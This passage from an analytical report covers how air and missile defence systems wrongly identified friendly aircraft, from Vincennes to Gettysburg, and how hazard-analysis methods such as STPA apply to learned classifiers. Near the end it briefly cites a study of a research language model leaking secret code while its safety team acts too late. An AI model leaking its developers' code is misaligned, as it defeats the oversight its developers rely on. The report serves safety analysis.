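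The altitude error came later and is harder to explain. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet, but in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer was calling out that it was descending. The large screens in front of the captain, William Rogers, could not display altitude in real time, though the figure was available on smaller consoles.

Fogarty suggested that the petty officer read out the distance and listeners took it for altitude, or that he mixed up the two figures. Both are possible because the numbers were similar. At 15 nautical miles the aircraft was at about 11,000 feet, and at 12 miles it was a little above 12,000. Someone who heard the falling distance, "twelve, eleven, ten", as altitude in thousands of feet might well think the aircraft was diving.

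The Navy historian Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, gives a different cause. Aegis had first labelled the airliner track 4474 and then changed it to 4131, the number another ship was using. The computer reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate data for the jet instead of the airliner, showing an aircraft descending at 450 knots.

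Fogarty's own timeline lends this some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator briefly selected a track numbered 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The airliner was then flying at about 360 knots, yet several of the crew later remembered 445 or 450. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that is a different fault from the reuse of 4474. Cox's explanation accounts for the speed better than Fogarty's, but it doesn't account for the altitude of 7,800 feet that some of the crew also recalled. Fogarty matched that altitude to the airliner as it fell after the hit.

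Several people had better information. One officer in the command centre jumped up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, watched the aircraft climb on his ship's independent radar, noticed that it emitted no fighter's radar signals, and judged it harmless. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced Aegis system gave *Vincennes* a better picture than his own.

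*Vincennes* broadcast warnings on the civilian and military distress frequencies, and the crew also took the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he was, the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

A fuller release of the inquiry, Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes reviews by two of his superiors, who disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. He blamed the captain's air defence adviser for repeating it without looking at the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of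 Staff, doubted that any single correction would have changed the outcome.

Crowe had a good reason, since standing instructions told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". Even without the F-14 report, the airliner would have kept that label and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. The default had classified the aircraft as an enemy before any sensor contributed anything, and Crist ordered a correction to the instruction.

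Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. During that time his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and a sharp turn threw books and loose equipment around the command centre. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used, but Cox records that other officers thought his aggressive handling of the ship had got him into the situation. *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, a fact the Navy at first left out of the public account.

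### Patriot in 2003: two jets taken for missiles

Patriot performed much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than it had at Dhahran. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

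The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, apparently coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

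Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, before the engines started, and it had worked. The Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF interrogation after that. It thought the most likely cause of the missing reply was a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a failed IFF, but the two airmen could use them only if they knew about the fault.

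Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The Board counted this as another contributory factor. The missing codes would have mattered if only Mode 4 had failed. If the transponder had lost power altogether, as the Board suspected, it would probably have been silent in both modes. Two identification modes give little extra protection when they share a power supply, because one fault can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

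The battery also could not see the wider air picture, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it had to reach battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

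*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a simpler account from US Central Command, which found that a transponder failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the jet and that the crew had followed the rules. The British account is stronger. It includes the transponder fault along with seven other factors, and a silent transponder cannot by itself make an aircraft look like a missile. The system's criteria for identifying missiles also had to be written so that a descending jet could meet them.

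In early April, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board's summary indicates that the system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile, but the full report is classified and the summary gives no cause specific to that aircraft. The summary also states that the data were often insufficient to establish exactly what had gone wrong in these incidents. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

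The Board identified general weaknesses. Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises before the war, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and the airborne radar aircraft routinely shared their tracks, but the links and software to do this were not in place. The Patriot operating method was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, and crews had learned to trust it. The Board recommended giving operators more control, and later research on the vigilance of Patriot crews addressed the same problem.

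The war Patriot crews faced was very different from a heavy missile attack. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If 1 per cent of the sorties flew with an IFF that did not answer, there would be 410 silent friendly flights against nine missiles, so a silent object would still be far more likely to be a friend. The system would then depend on its flight-profile criteria to tell friendly aircraft from missiles. If those criteria wrongly matched one in 40 of the silent flights, the system would report about as many false missiles as real ones.

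These numbers are illustrative, and the ratio would be different in a war with thousands of missiles. With numbers like these, a system can correctly identify nearly every aircraft it detects, yet a large share of its alarms can still be false.

### Iron Dome, 2018: interceptors fired at bullets

In March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against short-range rockets, launched around 20 interceptors in response to machine-gun fire from Gaza. The Israeli military said that nobody had launched a rocket at Israel and attributed the launches to the sensitivity of the system's settings. No friendly aircraft was in the way, but the false alarm used up expensive interceptors and set off sirens during the night.

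Iron Dome predicts where an object will land and ignores those that will fall on empty ground, so the system must have produced tracks for the bullets that looked like rockets heading for an area worth defending. The military's brief explanation does not establish how this happened, but it is consistent with a low threshold. The Israelis had reason to accept some false alarms, because missing a rocket is more likely to get someone killed than wasting an interceptor.

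### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024: friends marked unknown

The best-documented recent case happened in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time. The cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, was in charge of air defence for the group around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. It fired a missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected seconds before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. *Gettysburg*'s crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

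The Navy released its 152-page investigation, with redactions, in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quote it at length. Several systems should have shown the ship's crew that the jets were American, but that night all of them were faulty, limited or switched off for part of the time.

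The worst problems were with IFF. Sailors described replies that were out of date on the screen and Mode 5 replies that did not appear at all. Mode 5 was the successor to Mode 4, which had failed so often in 2003. The ship's combat system also failed to match IFF replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar data. Because of this interoperability failure, an aircraft could answer correctly and its reply would still not reach the track the crew were looking at.

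Link 16, the radio network through which the jets report their position and identity, had been unreliable for weeks. It went down completely for about three hours that evening and came back about two hours before the shooting. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had a problem with its radar.

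These seem to have been separate faults and limitations with no single hidden cause, and several were known to somebody on board. But according to The War Zone, the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing, and reports of the faults had not gone properly up the chain of command. The investigation describes an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems worked. A crew with that belief treats a missing reply as evidence about the aircraft, even though the fault is in their own equipment.

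People on *Gettysburg* believed that the carrier had already recovered all its aircraft, and they had tagged the two Super Hornets "unknown" instead of "friendly". At some point the ship's crew identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles, and the public accounts do not fully explain why. A jet approaching a carrier to land flies low and towards the ships, much like an anti-ship missile. The crew also had good reason to expect missiles. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the group had shot down two real cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time.

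Coordination was also poor. *Gettysburg* had rejoined the carrier group a few days before the incident and had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The air defence briefing did not reach every unit. When the Houthis responded earlier than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. *Gettysburg*'s captain was surprised enough by the change to telephone his superiors.

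At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that the crew had identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the group's watch took almost five minutes to give the order to cease fire. The two launches were about a minute apart, so even a quick order might not have spared the second jet, but the crew could have fired at several more jets in five minutes.

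U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The investigation itself attributes more of the shootdown to equipment, and the Navy's later spending also points to a larger role for equipment.

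Officers told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Some were in the software code, and the IFF interoperability problem also affected other ship classes. The repairs were still under way in December 2025. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The spending is good evidence that engineers found real defects, but not of how much those defects contributed to this shootdown.

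The Navy relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, of command in January 2025. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and judged it against all the information available to him. In 1988 Fogarty had judged Rogers by the information he actually used, and found him prudent. Rogers would probably have fared worse by the later standard, because his ship's consoles showed the correct altitude. Hodges had less accurate equipment, but he would have had more reason to distrust it if anyone had told him clearly what was broken.

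When he signed off the investigation, Vice Admiral George Wikoff wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. That seems accurate, since no one had considered the weak training, the faulty IFF and the unreliable data link together, although each was tolerable only while the others worked.

Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026. The public record does not yet firmly establish which weapon hit them or whether the cause was bad data, poor coordination or human error.

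### Which lessons carry over to learned components

The lesson about missing replies applies most directly to machine learning. *Vincennes* got no answer to its warnings, the Tornado did not answer an IFF interrogation, and on *Gettysburg* the IFF replies never reached the right track. In each case, the crew that fired treated the missing reply as evidence of an enemy. A classifier could learn to do the same. If its training data come from exercises in which IFF works, a missing reply will be a strong sign of a hostile object, and the classifier will weight it heavily. On a ship with a broken interrogator, it would then give friends high threat scores. Engineers have to deliberately supply information that lets it distinguish "no answer" from "not asked" and "equipment faulty".

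The Dhahran failure and the Tornado shootdown both involved assumptions that were reasonable for some other place. Patriot's clock was accurate enough for a few hours of operation in Europe, and its criteria for identifying missiles covered weapons from around the world instead of Iraq's. In a learned component, the choice of training examples replaces those written assumptions. A mismatch may be harder to notice there than it was for Patriot's engineers, who could look up how long they had expected a battery to run.

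Investigators could also find the fault in these cases. GAO traced the Dhahran error to particular machine instructions and calculated its size for any number of hours of operation, and the British Board identified criteria that were too broad. A learned classifier that mistakes a jet for a missile has no such instruction or criterion to correct. Its engineers can add examples and retrain it, but then they have to check that the new version has not become worse at something else. Investigators would need recordings of the component's exact inputs and outputs. Fogarty could reconstruct events second by second because *Vincennes* kept tapes, but Patriot had no built-in recorder in 1991.

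The *Vincennes* case is also the best argument in this record for giving software a larger part. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data, and a program reading that data would have had the right altitude. The program might still not have identified the aircraft, since, as Crowe pointed out, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. If it had accepted the crew's "F-14" label as an input, it would have repeated their mistake. The Tornado case supports the opposite conclusion, because there the machine made the false classification and people trained to trust it gave their approval.

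Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because inquiries follow deaths and lost aircraft, and there is no comparable record of the times a crew doubted a false track and held fire. The table sorts what is known about each case by the step that went wrong.

| Case | Wrong or missing data | Missing check | Human role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 (air defence) | A military IFF code attached to an airliner; false reports of a dive | Nobody compared the reports with the altitude on the consoles | Crew passed on errors; the captain fired while fighting gunboats | About 290 people killed |
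| Dhahran, 1991 (ballistic missile) | Clock error of a third of a second, which moved the search area by up to 687 metres | No stated limit on running time | Officials gave a vague warning; the crew had no track to judge | Scud not engaged; 28 killed |
| Tornado, 2003 (aircraft taken for an anti-radiation missile) | Over-broad criteria; no IFF reply | No link to the wider air picture; Mode 1 codes not loaded | Crew trusted the classification and fired within about a minute | 2 killed |
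| F/A-18, 2003 (aircraft apparently taken for a ballistic missile) | False missile classification; exact cause not public | Poor sharing of tracks between systems in general | Crew trained to trust largely automatic software | 1 killed |
| Iron Dome, 2018 (rocket defence) | Machine-gun fire taken for rockets | Settings too sensitive to exclude bullets | Role of the operators unclear | Around 20 interceptors spent |
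| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 (air defence) | Friendly jets marked unknown, then taken for cruise missiles | Watch crew not told that IFF was faulty | The captain fired; the group's watch officer was slow to order a cease-fire | One jet lost, another narrowly missed; both crews survived |

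## Listing the losses, hazards and unsafe commands

The inquiries into Dhahran, *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* worked backwards from a known disaster. Engineers building a new system have to work out how a disaster could happen before one does, so they use hazard analysis. They first list the losses, which are outcomes the system's owners will not accept. Then they list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For example, a battery whose computer has labelled an airliner as a missile is in a hazardous state even if the crew never fires.

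The rest of the analysis depends on which losses are listed. The US Department of Defense's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. This clearly covers an interceptor hitting an airliner, but it is a poor fit for a warhead that gets through and hits a city, because the enemy meant to hit it. Engineers tend to treat the failure to stop that warhead as a question of performance instead of safety. This split is risky in missile defence, because if an analysis counts only losses like the airliner, every rule that makes a battery slower to fire will appear to improve safety.

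### What four methods make of false data

The 2003 Tornado shootdown is a good test case because Patriot's computer applied its rules correctly when it classified the jet as a missile.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure. This works well for a radar transmitter that loses power. For the Tornado, an engineer might have written "wrong label" next to the classification software, but FMEA would not have helped them work out when correctly functioning software would produce one. Engineers use FMEA to find unreliability. Slides published by the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) make the general point that a system can be unsafe without being unreliable.

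Analysts start a fault tree by writing an accident at the top, such as "interceptor hits friendly aircraft", and work down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007) describes the method as one of the most efficient because every branch concerns an accident that matters. The tree includes false data as a cause only if an analyst thinks of it.

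The arithmetic can also mislead. Suppose a battery fires on a friendly jet only if the jet fails to answer IFF and the classifier also calls it a missile. Each happens on 1 per cent of friendly flights. If the two events are independent, the AND gate multiplies them:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one flight in 10,000

But a classifier that has learned to treat silence as a sign of an enemy might mislabel half of the silent jets:

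0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one flight in 200

The tree looks the same in both cases, and the danger is fifty times greater in the second.

MIL-STD-882E is mainly a process for rating hazards and deciding who may accept them. It requires engineers to search for hazards systematically and to consider software, interfaces and lessons from similar systems, but largely lets them choose the technique. Engineers using the standard would have given "friendly aircraft classified as missile" a high severity once they had identified it as a hazard.

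System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands and treats safety as a problem of control. Its developer, Nancy Leveson of MIT, had objected that most accident models describe a chain of events, which suits the failure of physical parts (Leveson, 2004). In STPA, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback. It also holds a process model, which is its current picture of whatever it controls. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) explains that accidents often happen because that picture differs from reality.

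This makes STPA the best of the four methods for identifying hazards from false data. Patriot's process model represented a Tornado jet as a missile, and STPA has analysts ask directly how such a mismatch could arise. That question leads them to the classification criteria, but they still have to know that a descending jet can meet those criteria.

### The Pentagon's standard, software and AI

MIL-STD-882E rates the risk of a mishap by combining its severity with its probability. The top severity category, "catastrophic", covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A table assigns each pair a high, serious, medium or low risk. For example, a catastrophic mishap with a "remote" probability is a serious risk.

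The standard does not use this approach for software, because engineers cannot estimate from past data how often a particular software function will fail. Instead, it requires more work the more control the software has and the more severe a mishap could be. These are the requirements when a mishap could kill someone.

| Control the software has | Required work |
|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
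| 2. Acts but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that needs an immediate set response | The same |
| 3. Needs another controller to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
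| 5. Has no safety role | None |

If a programme skips the work required in the first two rows, its manager must either fund that work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. In the third row, the risk counts as serious.

A classifier that only advises a crew would probably go in category 3, provided the safeguards around it are independent. *Gettysburg* had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and all of them were faulty or limited on the same night. A classifier with safeguards like those belongs in category 2 at least.

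Code analysis is also poorly suited to a learned classifier, because engineers could examine every line of its code without discovering how it treats a missing IFF reply. The required work is meant to give confidence that software performs as specified, but nobody can completely specify what a warhead looks like to a radar.

Green (2023) reports in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, had no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, and its cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking". But the draft's index for rating AI was unfinished.

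The Pentagon amended MIL-STD-882E in September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, this "Change 1" added considerations about harm to civilians, along with minor edits. A year later, a working group that includes the MDA had listed 62 gaps in the standard. According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the Air Force would write a new version, 882F, only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. In mid-2026, GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still listed that version as current, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a successor.

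Engineers have only partial substitutes for a common standard covering a network that joins Army, Navy and Space Force systems. Green describes a Navy engineer's fourteen tasks for developing AI, from writing requirements to testing. A Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems (2021) has sections on safe machine learning and on "deterministic checkpoints". *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents the approach of the Army's missile command.

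### The Missile Defense Agency's assessment

The MDA used a method based on STPA to assess the whole Ballistic Missile Defense System. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes the work. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for a safety engineering company. Leveson dates the analysis to 2005, just before deployment and field testing, and calls it one of STPA's first uses on a real system.

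The assessment came late because many of the parts already existed. Aegis, the early warning satellites and the ground-based interceptors had been developed separately, each with its own safety programme, and the new risk came from joining them. By the time of the assessment, design changes were difficult, and the analysts had to work from existing documents that might be wrong or out of date.

The analysts drew a control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback returns. It included people as well as machines. Senior commanders control operators through orders, training and procedures, operators control software, and software controls launchers. The analysts then took each command in turn and asked how it might be unsafe in four ways:

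1. Nobody gives a command that safety requires.
2. A controller gives an incorrect or unsafe command.
3. The command comes too early, too late or out of order.
4. A correct command stops too soon.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional interceptor system and the hazard of an inadvertent launch. The "fire enable" command tells a launch station to start accepting launch tasks, which it rejects until then. If the command arrives by mistake, the station becomes ready to launch, and one more error could fire an interceptor. If "fire enable" and "fire disable" arrive in the wrong order, the station could stay ready while everyone thinks it is safe. The fourth form does not apply because "fire enable" is a single message.

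Next, the analysts looked for reasons a controller might give the command, one of which is old data. The fire control computer sends "fire enable" when an operator enters "weapons free" and the system has at least one active track. Operators choose whether a track becomes inactive after a period without radar data, after its predicted impact time, or after a confirmed interception. If an operator switches off all three conditions, every track stays active. An accidental "weapons free" would then prepare the launcher to fire even with no threat in the sky.

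Another path involves tests, in which crews regularly connect the launch station to a simulator. The station reports whether it has live interceptors attached, but after a change that report takes a moment to arrive, and until it does the computer could send a test command to a live launcher. This closely resembles NORAD's mistake of November 1979, when test data reached a live display.

Leveson adds a third path, in which the system identifies a threat and sends "fire enable". The system then determines that the object is friendly and sends "fire disable" on a different channel. If the first message is slow, the two arrive in reverse order and the launcher stays enabled.

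No part fails in the first two paths, and the third needs only a delay, so an FMEA would probably have missed all three. For the old-track path, the specification required an "active" track without making clear what that meant, and the analysts learned the meaning by interviewing the developers.

Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment gave managers a sound basis for accepting risks, that the MDA used it to plan fixes, and that analysts update it when the system changes. They do not say how many paths they found in the real system or how many the MDA closed. The published paths are technically plausible, but the claim that the assessment succeeded comes from the people who carried it out.

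Their choice of hazard also limited the analysis. They wrote that a missing "fire enable" might matter for the mission but could not cause an inadvertent launch, and they did not pursue it further. That was correct for the hazard they had chosen, but if a warhead is incoming, a missing "fire enable" could allow it to destroy a city.

### Systems that are each safe alone

Patrick Redmond, an Australian air force officer, studied the same network for a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. He argued that connecting systems creates new ways for accidents to happen but no new kinds of accident, because each weapon could already hit the wrong thing. For example, a destroyer that takes targets from an aircraft can choose a wrong target through the aircraft's error as well as its own.

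Redmond distinguishes several kinds of hazard that don't belong to any single system. The most important here is the interface hazard, in which one system passes an error to another. In his example, American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. A radar aircraft had correctly identified the helicopters as friendly, but they appeared to the fighters as unidentified.

Two other kinds of hazard can occur without any system failing. In an interoperability hazard, the receiver misunderstands a correct message, perhaps because one system measures angles from true north and the other from magnetic north. A reconfiguration hazard arises when the network's structure changes. For example, one command centre might put an interceptor into maintenance mode, and a second centre, unaware of this, might take control and try to launch it.

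Searching for such hazards by hand would take far too long, so Redmond wrote a program. He described each system by its inputs, its outputs and the accidents it could cause. He then applied guide words, a technique from the older method of hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), to every message. The guide words include "late", "omission" and "subtle incorrect", which means that the value is wrong and the receiver cannot detect the error. The program searched for chains in which one system's wrong output led to an accident in another.

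Redmond's program found 364 interface hazards in a simplified missile defence of eleven systems. In the top-rated example he published, an Aegis ship sent a subtly wrong target type, which led to a Patriot interceptor hitting a friendly system. Redmond concluded that the most significant hazard was labelling a friendly object as a threat. When he added an imaginary launch detector whose only possible error was to report a launch that had not happened, the program found eighteen more hazards.

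The number 364 is not a count of real dangers, because Redmond invented the data based on each system's general role and his program searched only certain kinds of chain. The result for the extra detector is more useful because one new source of false reports created many new paths to an accident, and Golden Dome is meant to connect a large number of sensors.

His method also generally rates a long chain as less likely than a short one, which makes sense if each system along the way might catch the error. But a command centre that only forwards the label it receives catches nothing, and might make the label look more trustworthy to the crew at the end of the chain.

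### A worked example with a learned classifier

The fictional battery in this example protects a city and its airport against short-range ballistic missiles, using tracks from its own radar and a distant one. A learned classifier scores each track, other software recommends launches, and a crew approves or rejects each one.

The owners will not accept three losses:

- L1: An enemy missile kills people in the defended area.
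- L2: An interceptor kills people in a friendly or civilian aircraft.
- L3: The battery runs out of interceptors during an attack.

These lead to three hazards:

- H1: The battery is committed to firing at something that is not a threat (L2, L3).
- H2: A missile is heading for the defended area, and the battery is not preparing to engage it while it still can (L1).
- H3: The battery is spending more interceptors on a missile than it needs to (L3).

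The control structure has four controllers.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Regional headquarters | Rules for firing; "weapons free" or "hold" | Reports from the crew; the wider air picture |
| Crew | Approve, reject or cancel a launch | Tracks, scores and equipment warnings on the display |
| Fire control software | Launch interceptor; point the radar at an object | Tracks, scores and launcher status |
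| Engineering team | Install a new classifier; change its threshold | Test results; recordings from the field |

The classifier is missing from the first column because it gives no commands. It is part of the feedback, since it turns measurements into labels that both the crew and the fire control software rely on. A wrong label therefore affects both controllers. The crew's approval is an independent check only if the crew can also see information that did not come from the classifier.

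The next step is to check the "launch interceptor" command, which the fire control software sends to the launcher, against the four forms of unsafe command. On duration, the MDA's analysts considered only commands that stop too soon. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses a version of STPA that also covers commands that last too long.

| Form | When the command is unsafe | Hazard |
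|---|---|---|
| Not given | A missile is heading for the city, within reach, and no other battery is engaging it | H2 |
| Given wrongly | The object is an aircraft, a decoy or an empty rocket stage, or the order carries the wrong track number | H1 |
| Mistimed | Too early to tell the warhead from debris; too late to reach it; after the crew has cancelled | H1, H2 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A salvo ends after a false report of a kill, or continues after the target has been destroyed or proves friendly | H1, H2, H3 |

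The last row applies only because this command can start a salvo. A single interceptor launches in an instant, so the command's duration would be irrelevant.

#### A launch at a friendly jet

This scenario begins with a command given wrongly. The distant radar supplies the track of a jet returning to the airport. The battery's IFF equipment works, but it queries only objects that the battery's own radar is tracking. The message format uses the same value, "no reply", for an aircraft that did not answer a query and for one that was never queried.

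The classifier learned from exercises in which IFF always worked, so it gives "no reply" great weight and scores the descending jet 0.93 for "missile". The crew treats the high score and the missing reply as two independent pieces of evidence, although the score came largely from the missing reply. They approve the launch, with every part having worked as its designers intended.

A safety constraint states what the system must always or never do to prevent this. Here, the constraint could be that the fire control software must not count a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat unless the equipment confirms that it recently queried that object and was able to receive an answer. The engineers would need to add a "not asked" value to the message and retrain the classifier with it. Testers can check the constraint by feeding in friendly tracks that nobody has queried.

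This rule could make the crew hesitate over a real missile, which would make H2 more likely. Engineers can reduce that risk by exempting objects that move faster than any aircraft, since IFF status hardly matters for an object as fast as a Scud. The exemption should apply only when the battery's own radar has measured the speed of that object, because a reported speed may belong to a different one. On *Vincennes*, the captain may have received accurate figures for the wrong aircraft.

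#### No launch at a real warhead

In the other scenario, the software fails to give a necessary command. An enemy fires a new type of missile whose warhead separates from its rocket body. The classifier was trained on data from flight tests and simulations of older missiles. The new warhead resembles a spent rocket stage in that data, so the classifier gives it a score of 0.2 for "warhead".

The fire control software removes low-scoring objects from the crew's list and points the radar at others. If a warhead scores low, the radar then takes few new measurements that could correct the score. The crew cannot see the decision, so it has no reason to object. Patriot's misplaced search area had a similar effect at Dhahran.

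A suitable constraint is that *the software must not hide an object or stop tracking it on the classifier's score alone while the object could land in the defended area and an interceptor could still reach it*. Following this constraint uses radar time and may lead the crew to fire at some rocket stages, which increases H1 and H3. A large attack may produce too much debris to track all of it, so headquarters would have to decide beforehand which objects to drop, instead of relying on a threshold that an engineer chose for other reasons.

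Leveson argues that the same analysis covers accidents and attacks, since a false process model is dangerous whatever made it false. Both constraints therefore apply whether the warhead resembles a rocket stage by accident or because the enemy designed it to. But an enemy can study a defence and look for whatever its constraints fail to cover, so how rarely a gap arises by accident is a poor guide to how often an enemy would exploit it.

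MIL-STD-882E ranks the ways to carry out such constraints. Removing the hazard by design comes first, followed by changes that reduce it, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. The Army's warning before Dhahran about "very long run times" belonged to this lowest-ranked category, procedures and training.

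### How far to trust STPA

Recent work has applied STPA to AI systems in other fields. Mylius analysed a scenario in which an AI company uses a language model for research and the model might leak secret code. He found that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, such as a safety team shutting the model down too late. This is a single demonstration, so it cannot show how many causes a good discussion among experts would have missed.

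Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing these sooner "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is the most concrete evidence of benefit here, and the trial took little effort. But the judgement was made in hindsight, and the trial did not involve a weapon or a learned component.

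*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives analysts prompts about AI for each part of a control loop, including its sensors and process model. The paper considers a simple loop during operation and does not fully address systems with several AI agents, no single controller, or control shared between people and AI. A missile defence network may have all three. An analyst would also have to add the training stage, where both errors in the worked example began.

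STPA depends heavily on its analysts. Pereira and colleagues consider it an advantage that the analysis has a clear end, when the team has examined every command. But the team can examine only the commands on its diagram. If nobody draws the link to the distant radar, the analysis will leave out the tracks that the radar supplies.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson defends this on the grounds that software and people do not fail at random as worn parts do. The Dhahran clock fits her argument, since its error grew at the same rate on every run. But commanders need to know how often the dangerous conditions occur to decide which problem to fix first. An analyst can use STPA to find the path from an unanswered IFF query to a launch, and then use flight records to count how often friendly aircraft fail to answer.

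Leveson would not use STPA to justify a learned component in the most critical systems. She wants AI kept out of nuclear command and control because, in her view, no analysis, including her own, can make it trustworthy enough. Her essay treats missile defence as part of that problem. The two constraints in the worked example partly meet her objection, since they limit the damage from a wrong score without assuming that the classifier is reliable, but they offer no protection on a path that the analysts missed.

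## Operators who trust the system too little or too much

A safety constraint can limit what software does with a wrong score, but the crew still has to decide whether to believe the score. A trust deficit is a lack of confidence in the system's data or recommendations, which leads operators to delay, override or ignore them. Over-trust is acting on the system's output despite available evidence that should have raised doubt.

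Cruz and colleagues, the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) students, analysed a trust deficit in detail, using a scenario in which people and software disagree about how to respond to a nuclear attack.

### A missile approaches and the recommendations differ

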